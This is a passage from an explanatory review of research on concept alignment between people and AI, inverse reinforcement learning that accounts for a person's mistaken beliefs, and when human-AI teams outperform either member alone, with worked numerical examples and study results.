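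*Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) describes a later method that aims to get the same benefit by using people's preferences alone to align what a robot learns from images. According to the paper, earlier methods depended on hand-picked features or simple inputs such as positions.

### Must concepts agree before values can?

*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) makes the stronger claim that AI systems and people must share concepts before anyone can try to align their values. An earlier paper, *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), gives the example of a pedestrian standing in a bike lane. An observer who assumes that the pedestrian knows what a bike lane is might conclude that the pedestrian wants to be hit by a bicycle.

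The problem affects inverse reinforcement learning, a method that works backwards from someone's behaviour to the goals that would explain it. Standard versions assume that the person understands the situation correctly. Rane and colleagues instead infer the person's goals and understanding together:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃)

Here ζ is the path the person took, R is what they value, and T̃ is how they think the world works.

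In the main example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the only way to the bakery is through a building she wrongly thinks is locked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked concludes that she prefers fast food. A second observer, who starts with even odds on both her preference and whether she knows, puts the chance that she prefers fast food at only two-thirds. If Alice later goes to the bakery when it is on an open street, the second observer can work out that she prefers the bakery and had thought the building was locked.

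The researchers tested this with simulated people walking through mazes to a pink or a yellow goal. Some walkers noticed shortcuts through the obstacles and others didn't. In the hardest case, a walker who preferred pink but missed the shortcuts reached the pink goal in only one of three mazes. The standard method confidently concluded that the walker preferred yellow, while the joint method correctly chose pink. When 100 people watched the same paths, 70% got this case right and at least 98% got each of the others. Their answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's and 0.76 with the standard method's, but these figures come from only four cases.

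Rane and colleagues also derive a limit on how much ignoring a person's understanding can cost:

γ R_max / (1 − γ)² × mismatch

R_max is the largest reward, γ is the weight of a reward one step later relative to one now, and the mismatch is the largest difference between what an action does and what the person expects it to do. The factor γ/(1 − γ)² is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99, so a small misunderstanding could greatly reduce the total reward in a long task. The formula gives only an upper limit, so it doesn't show that the loss is usually large.

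The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the word "prerequisite" suggests. The standard method failed only where the missing concept changed what the walker could do. The successful method represented the shortcuts and allowed for the possibility that the walker might not know about them, so its concepts also differed from the walker's. An observer as ignorant as Alice could also infer that she prefers the bakery, but couldn't tell her how to reach it. A helpful assistant therefore needs to model the person's concepts while keeping its own more complete knowledge.

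The chatbots in the study by Wynn and colleagues are another problem for the strong claim. They made almost no immoral choices, although the similarity ratings given by those tested matched people's only modestly. A defender of the claim could plausibly reply that these models do have the relevant concepts, and that asking for numerical ratings measures them poorly. But then a low similarity score wouldn't show that a model lacks the concepts needed to learn human values.

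### Partners with different errors

Resemblance can be a drawback in joint decisions, as when a doctor and a model miss the same tumours. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) studies a procedure in which a second person decides whenever the first person and the machine disagree. In the paper's simulations, the procedure was less likely to beat both the machine and a majority vote of people when human and machine decisions were more strongly correlated.

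*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) shows mathematically that a human-AI team outperforms both its members only if at least one of them can recognise and correct the other's errors. It also found that a much stronger AI can reduce the benefit of teamwork because people stop correcting it. Teams could still gain when people relied too readily on the AI, as long as the person and the AI made different errors.

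Combining a person's forecasts with a model's can improve on the model alone, but the conditions for this can be hard to meet. Suppose a model's typical error is 1 point and a person's is 2, and their errors are unrelated. A simple average of their forecasts has a mean squared error of 1.25, which is worse than the model's 1. Giving the model four times the person's weight reduces it to 0.8, but even with the best weights the gain disappears if the correlation between their errors reaches 0.5. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that current models don't naturally meet the conditions for a gain across a range of real forecasting tests, and that prompts designed to make the models' errors differ from people's had little effect.

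There may also be few AI errors that people can correct. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that human and AI errors hardly overlapped on one dataset, where people and the AI disagreed on 60% of items. But on some datasets, people were right and the AI wrong on only 5 to 14 items. To benefit, a team would have to recognise those items in advance.

An AI's mistakes can also mislead people. In *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026), participants looked at an image, and an AI then suggested a set of possible counts. Some participants who had started with the right answer abandoned it when the AI's set left it out. Those who had started without it found it mainly when the set included it. An AI whose errors differ from a person's can therefore spoil correct answers as well as fix wrong ones. Agreement isn't a reliable sign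 of good teamwork either. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), participants who couldn't correct the concepts behind a model's answer seemed to trust the model too much.

Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) try to combine the two kinds of partner in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* In their model, people keep their own answer when they feel confident. When they are unsure, the probability that they follow the AI equals the share of confident cases on which it agrees with them. Suppose people alone get 60% of the unsure cases right and the AI gets 90%. If the AI agrees with them on 95% of the confident cases, the team gets 88.5% of the unsure cases right. If it agrees on only 70%, people follow it less and the team gets 81%. An AI that copied people's answers on the unsure cases would leave them at 60%.

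The researchers therefore trained one AI to agree with people when they are confident and another to be accurate when people are unsure, and switched between the two. On pictures of everyday objects and dog breeds, this raised estimated team accuracy by up to 9% over a standard AI. However, no one worked with the system. The researchers estimated people's answers and confidence from a pilot study of 500 pictures, and assumed that people trust an AI that agrees with them.

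"Alignment" in that study means giving the same answers as people, which doesn't require human-like representations. Different kinds of human-likeness seem only loosely linked, so a model might organise pictures as people do and still make fewer or different errors. If so, it could be both easy for people to understand and useful for checking their answers.

### When people decide with the model's help

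Testing that possibility requires changing a model's representations and then observing people as they use it, which very few studies have done. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) includes a good control for the first step. A vision model trained on records of where people look matched human attention better than a version trained on the same records shuffled among the pictures. But that result doesn't show how people use the model. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have changed a model's representational alignment and then measured users' trust in it, their ability to predict its errors, or the accuracy they and the model achieved together.

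An earlier exception is *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023). Participants decided whether a picture showed a butterfly or a moth, or whether a chest X-ray showed pneumonia. To help, a model showed them the most similar labelled example from each class, without giving its own answer. One version of the model had learned only to classify, while the other had also learned from thousands of judgments about which of two pictures looks more like a third.

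| Examples shown | Accuracy on butterflies and moths | Accuracy on chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the ordinary classifier | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Chosen at random from each class | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Chosen by the model trained on human judgments | 95.3% | 79.1% |

For butterflies and moths, the ordinary classifier's examples were worse than random ones. A classifier only has to separate the classes, so the images it treats as most similar needn't look alike to people.

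Liu and colleagues also tested whether the human judgments were responsible for the improvement, but only with a simulated person sorting invented insects. Accuracy was 94.9% with examples from a model trained on the simulated person's similarity judgments, compared with 72.3% when the training triplets came from class labels. Training only on judgments that compared pictures of the same class, and so contained no information about the labels, worked just as well (96.0%).

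The size of the gain for real people is puzzling. Other participants directly compared the two models' examples from the predicted class, and they judged the human-trained model's examples more similar to the picture only 53% of the time for butterflies and moths. The figure for X-rays was 52%, which isn't significantly different from chance.

The human-trained model clearly made people better at the task, but people working with it still didn't beat ordinary classifiers working alone, which were right on 97.5% of the butterflies and moths and 97.3% of the X-rays. The participants had no medical training, so radiologists might gain more from working with the model, because they have knowledge the model may lack.
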